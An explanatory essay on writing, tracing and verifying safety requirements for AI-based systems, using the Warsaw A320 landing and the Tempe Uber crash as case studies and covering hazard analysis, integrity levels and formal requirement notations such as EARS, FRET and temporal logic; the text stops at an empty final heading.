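# Requirements specification for safety-relevant AI systems: how requirement lists are written, traced and verified

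## Requirements, specifications and safety properties

A requirements specification is a document that states what a system must do and what it must never do. Engineers write them for aircraft, railway signals and medical devices, and developers now write them for AI systems such as cars that drive themselves on some roads, software that analyzes medical scans, and robots that share a factory floor with people. A system is safety-relevant when its failure can hurt someone. Developers use the specification to build the system, and someone must then show that the finished system complies with it.

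Showing compliance is harder, partly because the statements on a requirements list concern different things. "The car never strikes a pedestrian" is about the world. "The brake command goes out within a tenth of a second" is about the machine. "The road has lane markings" is about something the team isn't building. A team that confuses these can deliver a car that meets every written requirement and still crashes.

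### Requirement, specification and domain assumption

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson supplied the vocabulary for sorting these sentences, most fully in their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". They distinguish the machine, which is the computer and the software that developers will install, from the environment, which is the part of the world the machine is meant to affect. In *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, Zave writes that the environment is "the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

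A requirement states what must be true in the world once the system is in use. Jackson (1997) gives the example of a lift in *The meaning of requirements*. The customer wants the lift to come to the floor where somebody has pressed the button, a requirement that can be stated without mentioning a computer. The computer can only switch a motor on and off, set the motor's direction and read a sensor at each floor. A specification states how the computer must behave at its interface with the world so that the requirement is met.

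Domain assumptions connect the motor switch to the passenger's wish. They are statements about the environment that hold whatever the software does. Jackson lists several for the lift. The car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor starting upward. The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it. A rising car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. So a program that starts the motor and cuts the power when the sensor turns on will leave the car 0.25 inch below the floor. If worn brakes let the car coast 14 inches instead, the same program leaves passengers facing a step, even though the code contains no error.

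Jackson writes the relation as a formula:

E, S ⊢ R

Here E stands for the assumptions about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement, and ⊢ means that the right side follows logically from the left. He insists on an entailment rather than the weaker "if E and S, then R", because an if-then sentence could itself be one more claim about the world. The entailment holds only if R follows from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment. If a team relies on a fact that is missing from the listed assumptions, its argument has a gap, even if the fact is true.

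The grammar of a sentence does not show whether it is a requirement or a domain assumption. "The driver keeps both hands on the wheel" could be a fact the designers rely on or something the machine has to bring about, perhaps with an alarm. Zave and Jackson therefore mark each statement as a wish or a fact. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a teaching page that draws on their paper, classifies requirements and specifications as wishes and domain assumptions as facts.

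*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives three tests that a requirement must pass before a programmer can work from it. Everything it mentions must be visible at the interface, everything it constrains must be under the machine's direct control, and its conditions may refer only to what has already happened. The paper's example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo, where the customer wants entries never to exceed payments. This requirement fails the first test because the turnstile sends a signal when a visitor pushes the barrier but not when the visitor has gone through. The machine also cannot make anyone insert a coin. It can, however, lock the barrier, and the mechanism ensures that nobody enters without first pushing the barrier and that nobody can push it while it is locked. From these two facts, the developers can derive a rule about when to lock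 it. Gunter, Gunter and colleagues (2000) later published a condensed version of the scheme in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed in Warsaw while a storm front crossed the airfield. It ran off the end of the runway, hit an embankment and caught fire, and two people died. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes the braking logic in detail.

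The aircraft had two braking devices that would be dangerous in flight. The ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wing and destroy its lift, and the thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards. The designers therefore let both operate only when there were signs that the aircraft was on the ground. The spoilers would extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both gears were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers would deploy only if the shock absorbers on both gears were compressed, whatever the wheel speed. The crew could not override either condition.

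In Jackson's terms, which the investigators did not use, the case of the reversers comes out roughly like this:

- Requirement: the reversers deploy when the crew selects them on the runway, and never in the air.
- Specification: the reversers deploy if the crew has selected them and both shock absorbers signal compression, and otherwise stay shut.
- Domain assumption: both shock absorbers are under compression when the aircraft is on the runway, and only then.

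The assumption failed for nine seconds. Earlier flights had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, so the crew added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as their manual advised. The commentary in the *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explains that if the expected loss of airspeed never comes, this extra speed keeps the wings carrying weight and the aircraft floats. The pilot was also banking to the right against a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left gear registered contact only at 1,525 metres. In between, the nose wheel came down and the crew pulled the reverser levers to full, with no effect. When the left gear took the load, 1,275 metres of runway remained. The spoilers were fully out within two seconds, but the aircraft still crossed the end of the runway at 72 knots.

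Short versions of the story sometimes blame the wet runway for confusing the logic. The Main Commission put the nine-second delay down to the left shock absorber. Water did its damage mostly afterwards, by weakening the wheel brakes, which on the count of Höhl and Ladkin (1997) began to work only some thirteen seconds after touchdown. (The official report is inconsistent about what released those brakes. One passage makes them depend on a reference speed that the brake computer calculates, another on the 72-knot threshold.)

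The domain assumption in the list above contains two claims. The first, that compression happens only when the aircraft is on the runway, keeps the reversers shut in flight, and nothing in Warsaw contradicted it. The second, that compression always happens when the aircraft is on the runway, was false. Changing the logic to address the failure of one claim can weaken the protection that depends on the other. The investigators recommended that Airbus study an emergency means of using the spoilers and reversers regardless of the logic's criteria. Such an override might have saved the Warsaw flight, but it would also let a future crew deploy the reversers in the air.

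How much of the blame belongs to the design is disputed. The official finding names the crew's decisions as the cause and the design features as an influence on their actions. Höhl and Ladkin, who reanalysed the report with a method for mapping causes, concluded that the body of the report mentions fundamental causal factors that its conclusions omit. On either reading, the aircraft was serviceable and the devices armed when their logic prescribed, so the aircraft met the specification but not the requirement.

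In a lecture, the computer scientist Daniel Jackson (2007) used the accident as an example of an environmental assumption. The lecture also included the claim that bugs in code cause fewer than 3 per cent of software failures and a poor understanding of requirements more than 90 per cent, though a lecture slide is weak evidence for such figures. The underlying point does not depend on them. *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements* (Ladkin and Sieker, 2014) argues that software "just sits there" and that only the actions of the hardware it controls can be safe or unsafe. Calling a program safe therefore also involves a claim about its surroundings.

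### Safety and liveness

The two halves of the Warsaw requirement also differ in logical form. "Never in the air" is what formal methods call a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. "Deploys on the runway", as worded, is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined it formally in the 1980s.

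More exactly, any violation of a safety property shows up in a finite record of the system's behaviour, and no later behaviour can undo it. At the zoo, the property "entries never exceed payments" is broken as soon as an eleventh visitor enters after only ten coins have been paid. A liveness property is one that no finite record can refute, because any record could still continue in a way that satisfies it. "Every call for the lift is eventually answered" is a liveness property, because the lift may still come however long a passenger has waited.

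That makes pure liveness a weak requirement for a braking system. In Warsaw the spoilers did eventually extend, but the crew needed them to extend by a deadline. With a deadline, the requirement becomes a safety property. For example, "the spoilers extend within one second of touchdown" can be refuted by a single landing in which they extend late. Usage varies, and Jackson calls a statement of the form "cause this event within time t" a liveness description, although it is a safety property by the definition here.

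The technical sense of "safety" also differs from the everyday one. A rule that a theatre never sells the same seat twice is a safety property, although no one's life depends on it. A machine that does nothing satisfies many safety properties. Jackson and Zave remark that their rule about the order of pushes and entries would remain true if no visitor ever came. A car that never leaves its parking space can therefore satisfy a list made up only of prohibitions, which is why requirement lists also include what the system is for. Engineers who want a computer to check either kind of property write it in a notation such as temporal logic.

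### Verification, validation and the operational design domain

Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks whether those requirements are the right ones. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the main scientific advisory body in the United States, similarly describes verification as checking whether the developers built the system correctly and validation as checking whether they built the right system.

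Domain assumptions are easy to overlook when testing software against its specification. A test engineer who feeds simulated strut signals into the A320's logic could see the software pass every test without learning whether those signals reliably show that a real aircraft is on the runway. Somebody has to check that link separately, against actual landings. Jackson treats this as validation, done through careful study and conversations with domain experts. For the A320, pilots and aerodynamicists could have said how long a fast, banked aircraft may roll on one main gear.

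Some assumptions are true only in some places or at some times. Developers can handle these by stating an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, in which the system is meant to work. The National Academies give the example of an automated car meant only for freeways in daylight and good weather. The developers then promise that the system will meet the requirement only under those conditions.

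It also requires someone or something to notice when the conditions no longer hold. The A320 had an operating limit of this kind, a tailwind of at most 10 knots. The flight recorder shows a tailwind of about 18 knots at touchdown, and the crew did not act on the wind display in front of them. An automated car may have to check the conditions itself, and could use satellite positioning to recognise a freeway and a camera to judge light and fog. The National Academies point out that if this detector is a learned component with errors of its own, the car will sometimes be wrong about whether it is inside its ODD. Even within its ODD, such as on a sunny freeway, a car can meet a type of vehicle that its developers had never seen.

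### Why a learned component is different

In conventional software, a reviewer can find the code that implements each sentence of the specification. In a lift program, for example, one line waits for the sensor and another stops the motor. A reviewer can't do this with a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A neural network calculates its output using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure fits to labelled examples, and no single weight corresponds to a sentence in the specification.

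Even if someone could read a network's weights, they would still need a specification to check them against, and for many of the tasks that developers give to networks, none exists. The lift's designers could state the exact range in which the floor sensor is on, from 8.25 inches below to 0.25 inch above. The equivalent specification for a car's camera would define the arrays of pixel values that occur when, and only when, a pedestrian is ahead, and nobody can write it. The concept of a pedestrian is also imprecise. It is unclear whether it includes a person sitting on a stationary scooter, a child in a toy car or a worker whose upper half sticks out of a manhole. The National Academies raise the same difficulty about a simpler object when they ask how one would specify that there is a car in an image.

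Engineers have always had to cope with vague words. Jackson gives the example of airline software, where it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the research literature, still cites Zave and Jackson for the advice to keep vague and abstract terms out of requirements. But in the systems they had in mind, the vagueness stayed in the environment. Jackson thought it reasonable to demand formality at the interface because engineers had made the interface exact. People may argue over whether one car hit another, but not over whether someone hit a key on a keyboard. A camera also delivers exact numbers, but the specification has to relate those numbers to the word "pedestrian", which brings vagueness into the one document that was supposed to be free of it.

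In practice, the training data take the place of the missing written requirement. According to the National Academies study, the data specify correct functioning, but always incompletely, because no one can collect every possible input. Safety for an input between two training examples depends on a smoothness assumption, namely that the response should lie between their labels. Data can also specify the wrong thing. If an annotator forgets to draw a box around a person, the example trains the system as if no one were there. In one case the study describes, a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, a rule that no engineer would have written down but that the examples supported.

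Developers can still specify a learned component in part, for instance by setting a maximum rate of missed detections under stated conditions. Mathematical proofs exist for some narrow properties, such as resistance to small changes in pixel values, but according to the National Academies, those methods do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

A listed feature is a capability or safeguard that a document says the system has, whether or not there is evidence for it. A verified property is a precisely stated property that someone has shown to hold by a named method, under stated assumptions, for a given version of the system. "Pedestrian detection" in a car's brochure is a listed feature. To make it a verified property, the maker would have to state, for example, that version 3.1 of the software detects at least 99 per cent of adults standing within 40 metres,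 in daylight on dry roads, and provide track test results that support the claim.

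## How a requirements list is drawn up, and what "optimal" can mean

Engineers can only verify properties that somebody has written down, so what they can verify depends on how the requirements list is drawn up. They usually start by stating what the system is for and where it will work. Next they look for ways it could hurt someone, rate those hazards, and set a safety goal for each one that matters. Then they choose an architecture, which is a division of the system into parts, and allocate requirements to the parts. In practice, they repeatedly return to earlier steps as they work through the later ones.

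### The use, its conditions and the hazards

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, University of York, 2026) describes in detail one way to draw up a requirements list. It is for developers of systems that make decisions without direct human control. The first four of its eight stages produce the requirements.

Developers begin by listing the tasks the system performs by itself. An office robot, for example, may deliver packages but depend on a person to load them. Developers then describe the operating domain, much as a carmaker describes an ODD. This description can be too coarse. If it only mentions "doors", it omits that some doors are translucent, and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, may not detect those. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, "people" doesn't distinguish children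 from adults. Too much detail is also a problem, because the number of combinations soon exceeds what anyone can analyse.

To find the hazards, the analysts go through each decision the system will face. For example, a robot that may have an object in its path can continue at the same speed, continue more slowly, steer around the object, or stop and wait. For each option, the analysts work out what happens if the robot has detected the object, if it has missed the object, and if there is no object. Continuing towards a missed object ends in a collision. Stopping can also be hazardous, since a stationary robot can be an obstruction. In another of the York examples, a car at a roundabout stops for a cyclist who isn't there, and the vehicle behind may run into it.

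The finished entry combines what the system is doing, the state of the environment and the decision. In this case, the robot is following its planned path, an object is in the path, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. The entry leaves out the robot's estimate of the situation, because a wrong estimate is only one possible cause. For example, an automated insulin pump could register a rise in blood sugar correctly and still leave the infusion rate unchanged.

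This procedure treats decisions systematically, but it can't guarantee that the analysts have thought of every situation. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list all the scenarios on an urban street. Any scenario inside the operating domain that the analysts miss goes unanalysed and therefore unprotected. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) trace the same gap to environments that change after the design is finished, which can make a specification incomplete even if nobody edits it.

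### Rating hazards, and looking for unsafe commands

After listing hazards, a team needs to rate them to decide where to focus its effort. Carmakers usually do this with the hazard analysis and risk assessment in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Analysts combine a malfunction, such as unintended braking, with a driving situation and give the combination three scores: severity of injury (S0 to S3), exposure, or how often the situation arises (E0 to E4), and controllability, or how easily the driver or others could avert the harm (C0 to C3, where C3 is the hardest).

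A table in the standard converts the scores into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Engineers remember the table as a sum. If no score is zero, S + E + C = 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower requires only ordinary quality management (QM). The analysts then write a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake hard without cause", and assign it that level.

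The controllability score depends on a domain assumption about people. Suppose an automated car fails to brake for a pedestrian, and the analysts choose S3 and E4. If they expect an alert driver to step in nearly every time, they choose C1, and the sum of 8 gives level B. If nobody is watching the road, they have to choose C3, and the sum of 10 gives level D.

A safety goal must also include a threshold for how safe is safe enough, which analysis alone cannot settle. The UK Law Commission asked the public to choose among three standards for automated cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. According to Hawkins and colleagues, no option won a majority. They treat the threshold as an input that somebody else must supply.

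Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a different method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Then they draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and machines give commands to which others, and what feedback comes back. In the third step they go through each command and look for conditions that would make it an unsafe control action. In the fourth they look for reasons why the controller might behave that way. A command can go wrong in four ways, shown here for the brake command of an automated car:

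| How the command goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| It does not come | No braking while a person is crossing the car's path |
| It comes when it should not | Full braking on a clear road with a lorry close behind |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts after the last moment at which the car could have stopped |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release while the person is still in front of the car |

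The analysts turn an unsafe control action into a requirement by reversing it. For example, "the driving computer does not command braking while a person is crossing the car's path" becomes "the driving computer must command braking whenever a person is crossing the car's path or is about to". The fourth step adds requirements. The car might not brake because the camera misses the person, the software loses track of them, or a filter against false alarms blocks the command, and each of these causes needs a countermeasure. If a learned component detects people, someone must also turn the requirement into numerical thresholds for the model.

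The "while" clause contains most of the requirement's content. An analyst who writes "while a person is on a crosswalk" produces a much narrower requirement, and the method has no check that would catch this.

Hazard and risk assessment ranks hazards, but in ISO 26262 it starts from malfunctions. STPA also covers cases in which every part works as designed and the command is still wrong, and it treats human operators as controllers whose errors need explaining. It doesn't rank hazards, so a team can use STPA to find them and the ISO scores to rank them. In both methods, the analysts have to supply the situations themselves.

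In her chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, Leveson also argues that hazard analysis should continue throughout design rather than finish before it begins, generating constraints while engineers are still making the decisions those constraints affect. She wants engineers to record the assumptions behind each analysis, because many accidents happen when a later change to the system or its surroundings invalidates a forgotten assumption.

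### From the whole system to its parts

In the York guidance, the first safety requirements describe only behaviour that an observer could see from outside the system. For example, a car must keep enough distance from the vehicle in front to react if that vehicle suddenly brakes. Hawkins and colleagues call this stage tier 0, and they would not accept a requirement about the braking system here. Those requirements come later, once the design includes a braking system.

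At tier 1, the engineers might divide the car into sensing, control and actuation. At tier 2, they divide sensing into cameras, lidar and satellite positioning, and control into perception, decision and planning. They can divide perception again, but a camera bought ready-made needs no further division. At every tier, the engineers write requirements for the new parts and check that, if each part meets its own requirements, the parts together would satisfy the requirement from the tier above.

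In an invented example of this check, both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The front car can brake at 8 m/s², and the automated car behind it can brake at 6 m/s² after taking half a second to react. A car that brakes steadily from speed v at rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. The front car therefore stops in 25 metres, while the automated car travels 10 metres before it brakes and about 33 metres while braking, so it must stay at least 18.3 metres behind. At tier 1, the engineers divide the half-second into 0.2 seconds for sensing, 0.1 for control and 0.2 for actuation.

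Suppose the available sensor takes 0.4 seconds. The reaction time rises to 0.7 seconds, and the necessary gap grows by 4 metres. The team can speed up another part, increase the gap or look for a different sensor, but it can't leave the requirements as they were. Hawkins and colleagues expect this kind of revision, particularly with bought-in components.

The example also shows why they do not accept a trace link on its own as evidence. A database could correctly record that the sensor requirement is derived from the distance requirement, and nobody reading the link would notice the missing 4 metres. They ask for an explanation of why the lower requirements are sufficient to meet the higher one. In effect, they want the entailment in Jackson's formula to hold at every tier.

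The list grows at each lower level of the design, partly because design decisions create hazards of their own. If the engineers add a filter to stop false braking, someone has to analyse what happens when the filter is wrong. For a part that uses machine learning, engineers move from SACE to a companion guide, AMLAS. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveys the research on this step and concludes that neither guide gives detailed instructions for wording such requirements or judging their quality. Hawkins is a lead author of both guides, which makes this criticism of them fairly credible.

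A system's architecture determines which safety requirements a learned component must meet. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) compare several architectures for aircraft systems in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*. If a neural network performs a function alone, it inherits every safety requirement on that function. They consider this unlikely to be acceptable where safety demands are more than minimal, because there is no generally accepted way to determine the failure rates of learned components.

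A second arrangement adds a simple monitor that can disconnect the network's output or mark it as invalid. This protects against wrong outputs, but it works only if losing the function is tolerable. It may not be tolerable for an emergency brake, because a monitor that blocks a false alarm can also block a real one. A third arrangement has a backup that takes over when the network fails, as long as something detects the failure. Fenn and colleagues point out that this is harder to arrange for learned components, which can be wrong without any sign of a fault.

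### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

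The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet ahead. She was crossing where there was no crosswalk. Uber's software predicted an object's path partly by assigning it a goal. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a lane would probably continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but its classification switched between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and was never pedestrian. With every switch the software discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as stationary or as travelling along the neighbouring lane.

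At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software placed her fully in the car's path. Stopping in time would by then have required braking harder than the 7 m/s² limit that Uber's engineers had set. They had also programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies, to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms and to let the operator take over. The car did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software was to brake at the permitted maximum only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe. The car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, but it hit her at 39 mph.

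The design omitted any provision for people who cross between intersections, but the one-second pause was a deliberate choice. The pause addressed a real hazard, the one in the second row of the brake table, but compromised the first and third rows.

People at Uber knew about jaywalkers, the hazard missing from the software's design. The company trained its operators on a closed course to watch for them, and operators told the investigators that they met jaywalkers on the road ("routinely" in one passage of the report, "occasionally" in another). The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

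Uber relied instead on the domain assumption that the operator would watch the road and intervene. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as one of several contributing factors. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. But it also cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, which makes the assumption doubtful for any operator. Shahbeigi and Hawkins present the crash as a notable case of deficient safety requirements. That is fair but incomplete, because the official finding puts the operator first.

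Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Those figures come from the manufacturer and assume ideal sensors, but the British organisation Thatcham Research repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

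After the crash, Uber's engineers filled the gaps. The software could now assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere, it kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and it braked in an emergency without a pause, even when braking could only reduce the impact. Volvo's system now stayed on. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked in time. The company also reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. The result is therefore weak evidence about the problem that the pause was meant to solve.

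### What makes a requirement good

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the international standard for requirements engineering, lists criteria for judging requirements. In the 2018 edition, an individual requirement should have nine characteristics:

- necessary: without it, there would be a gap that no other requirement fills
- appropriate: its level of detail suits the part of the system it applies to
- unambiguous: readers can interpret it in only one way
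- complete: they need no further information to understand it
- singular: it states one thing
- feasible: engineers can achieve it within the project's limits
- verifiable: someone can show whether the system meets it
- correct: it accurately represents the need it came from
- conforming: it follows the agreed template and style

A set of requirements should be complete, consistent, feasible and comprehensible, and someone should be able to validate it.

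The criteria are stricter than they look. One sample requirement in the York guidance is that an insulin pump's alarms "shall not unnecessarily distract" intensive-care nurses from their other tasks. This is a real need, but two testers could disagree about any alarm until someone defines "unnecessarily". "Sufficient distance" in the car example is also vague, but it can be calculated from the braking rates and reaction time.

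Most of these checks need only the text and some knowledge of the project. Reviewers can spot an ambiguous word, and if the requirements are in a formal notation, a computer can find some contradictions. To check that the set is complete, however, reviewers have to compare it with the real world. They can confirm that every listed hazard has a requirement, but they can't learn from the document which hazards its writers left out. For example, Uber's one-second pause could have been written as a singular, feasible and easily verifiable requirement in a list that never mentioned people crossing between intersections.

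### "Optimal" as a choice among candidates

"Optimal requirements" is not a standard technical term. It has a definite meaning only once someone specifies the candidate requirements, what to maximise or minimise, and which limits apply. Choosing among the candidates is then an optimisation problem.

The best-known version is the next release problem, which Bagnall, Rayward-Smith and Whittley described in 2001. A software company can't afford everything its customers want in the next release. In the original problem, it selects which customers to satisfy, and requirements may depend on one another. The simplest form ignores these dependencies. Each candidate i has a value vᵢ and a cost cᵢ, and the company chooses a set that maximizes total value within a budget. Even this form becomes hard for large lists, because each new candidate doubles the number of possible sets.

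Here is an invented example with a budget of 10 and three known hazards, H1, H2 and H3:

| Measure | Value | Cost | Hazards covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | H1 |
| B | 9 | 3 | H2 |
| C | 8 | 4 | none |
| D | 4 | 4 | H3 |
| E | 6 | 5 | H1 and H3 |

Which set of requirements is optimal depends on the team's aim. If the aim is the highest value, the optimal set is A, B and C, which has a value of 27 and a cost of 10 but leaves hazard H3 uncovered. If the set must cover all three hazards and then have the highest value, it is A, B and D, with a value of 23 at the same cost. If the aim is to cover all three as cheaply as possible, it is B and E, with a value of 15 and a cost of 8.

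Instead of a strict rule, the team could award w bonus points for each hazard covered, as architects weight safety against reliability and other attributes when they compare designs. A, B and C would then score 27 + 2w, and A, B and D would score 23 + 3w. The second set wins only if w is greater than 4. With a lower weight, the first set wins, which includes a more valuable feature but leaves H3 uncovered. Because the result depends on w, readers need to know who chose it.

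Other researchers, beginning with Zhang, Harman and Mansouri in 2007, treat value and cost as two objectives and look for the Pareto front, the set of choices that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Within the budget of 10, the front for value and cost consists of doing nothing, A alone, A with B, and A with B and C. Neither of the sets that cover every hazard is on it. B and E together cost more than A and B and have less value, so a team that looked only at this front would miss them. They appear once the team adds the number of hazards covered as a third objective.

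A list can also be optimal in the narrower sense that it contains nothing unnecessary. For requirements in a formal notation, proof tools can compute a minimal set from which a given property still follows.

All of these calculations include only the hazards that someone has listed in the table. Suppose nobody has noticed a fourth hazard, H4, to people crossing between intersections, and only measure C would protect them. A program that searches for full cover will still recommend A, B and D or B and E, and will report that every hazard is covered. Once someone finds H4 and adds it to the table, the program can show that the cheapest full cover is B, C and E at a cost of 12, which is over budget.

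### Allocating integrity levels at the lowest cost

Optimisation also comes up when engineers divide a safety requirement between two redundant parts, as ISO 26262 allows. Developing a part to ASIL D takes far more work than developing it to ASIL A. An ASIL D requirement can be split into D and QM, C and A, or B and B. If QM counts as 0 and levels A to D count as 1 to 4, each permitted pair adds up to 4.

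Suppose a car has two ways of triggering the brakes for a pedestrian, a learned camera detector and a simple radar check, and the hazard arises only if both fail. The invented costs of developing each to a given level are:

| Part | QM | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | 2 | 10 | 25 | 60 | 150 |
| Radar check | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

The lowest-cost allocation gives QM to the detector and D to the radar check, for a total of 17. Giving B to both would cost 31, and giving D to the detector and QM to the radar check would cost 151. For a larger system, the rule is to minimise the total cost, provided that the levels in every group of parts whose joint failure causes the hazard add up to at least the hazard's level.

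Aviation has similar splits, but its letters run the other way, from E (least strict) to A (strictest). Fenn and colleagues describe a guideline under which the main channel can have level A and its backup level C. They suggest reversing this when the main channel is a learned component, so that the simpler backup has the stricter level.

The standards permit these splits only if the two parts are sufficiently independent, meaning that no common cause can disable both and a failure in one can't spread to the other. If the engineers in the car example can't show this, both parts must meet level D, and the cost rises from 17 to 165.

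Engineers have to establish that components are independent before the optimisation starts. If the detector and the radar check both send their commands through one processor, a fault in that processor alone can defeat both. The processor therefore forms a group of one and needs level D. If the model omits the processor, the program will still return 17 as the lowest cost. Learned components can also share causes of failure that do not appear in a wiring diagram. Two detectors on separate hardware may still miss the same pedestrian because their developers trained both on the same recordings.

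## Writing requirements in a form that a machine can check

Engineers usually write requirements in an everyday language such as English. Everyone on the project can read them, but a computer can't check whether two of these requirements conflict or whether a program meets them. To make such checks possible, engineers rewrite the requirements in a notation with an exact meaning. Much of the benefit comes from the rewriting itself, because the writer has to settle questions that the original sentences left open.

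### One sentence in four forms

Take the sentence "When an obstacle is near, the vehicle shall brake". Here it is again in three stricter forms:

| Form | The requirement |
|---|---|
| Free text | When an obstacle is near, the vehicle shall brake. |
| EARS | While the car is driving itself, when an obstacle comes near, the driving computer shall command braking. |
| FRETISH | `in automated mode when obstacle_distance < 45 Driving_Computer shall within 2 ticks satisfy brake_command` |
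| Temporal logic | G((near ∧ ¬Y near) → F[0,2] brake) |

In the last row, "near" is shorthand for "the car is in automated mode and obstacle_distance is below 45".

The free text leaves at least five things open: what counts as an obstacle, how near it must be, how soon the car must brake, how hard it must brake, and whether it must keep braking.

EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, is a small set of sentence patterns that Alistair Mavin and colleagues at the engine maker Rolls-Royce published in 2009. "When" introduces an event, "while" a state, "where" an optional feature, and "if ... then" an unwanted event such as a fault. The writer has to name the part that responds, so in a requirement about how a vehicle responds to a near obstacle, "the vehicle" becomes "the driving computer". The writer also has to choose between "when", for a response as the obstacle arrives, and "while",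 for a response that lasts as long as the obstacle is near. But the patterns allow vague words such as "near" and don't require a deadline.

FRETISH is the restricted English used by NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). *FRET Tutorial* (Pressburger, 2022) describes its fields. The scope is the mode in which the requirement applies, the condition is what triggers it, and the component is the part that must act. The response is what must be true, and the timing is when it must be true. FRET works with variables and comparisons, so a word like "near" has to be replaced with a number. It measures time in ticks, the steps of the system's clock.

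The numbers come from the braking example in the previous section. The car needs about 43 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so 45 metres is just enough for a stationary obstacle. Its control software has 0.1 seconds to respond, which is two ticks if the clock runs at 20 ticks per second. At 30 metres per second, the same car would need 90 metres, so the team must either keep it below 20 metres per second or make the distance depend on speed.

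If the writer leaves the timing field empty, FRET treats it as "eventually". A car could then comply by braking an hour after the obstacle came near. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) review four projects in which they used the tool. Of the 211 requirements in their timing counts, 66 use "eventually", by choice or by default.

The condition field is easy to misuse because a FRETISH condition sets off the response when it becomes true, and "always" means from then on. Pressburger's example is an autopilot that should hold its altitude whenever the pilot has selected that function. A natural first version, `if altitude_hold_selected the altitude_hold_autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude`, would require the autopilot to hold its altitude forever, even after the pilot had switched the function off. The corrected version moves the "if"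 into the response, so that the autopilot must always satisfy "if altitude_hold_selected then maintain_altitude".

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In NASA's definitions, G means "at every tick from now on" and F means "now or at some later tick". The [0,2] limits F to the next two ticks, and Y means "at the previous tick". The formula therefore requires the computer to command braking within two ticks whenever an obstacle is near and was not near one tick ago. FRET generates such formulas from the fields. In 2022 it had 160 templates, one for each combination of eight scopes, two kinds of condition and ten timings. Such a tool is useful, according to *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025), because developers who write in these logics directly often make mistakes, and some don't have the training to try.

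An exact formula can still be the wrong one. Suppose an obstacle comes within 45 metres, the computer commands braking two ticks later, and it releases the brakes one tick after that. The formula in the table holds, and the car rolls on. The team could delete the part with Y, so that the rule applies at every tick while the obstacle is near, but braking on every third tick would then be enough. A stricter version uses X for "at the next tick":

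G((near ∧ X near ∧ XX near) → XX brake)

If the obstacle has been near for three ticks in a row, the computer must command braking on the third. This stricter formula keeps the brakes on, but it never requires braking if the detector loses the object on every third tick. The pedestrian's changing classification in the Tempe crash shows that such flicker is a realistic worry. The formula also stops the car from driving off while anything stands within 45 metres, which would be a problem in a car park.

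### Checks before anything is built

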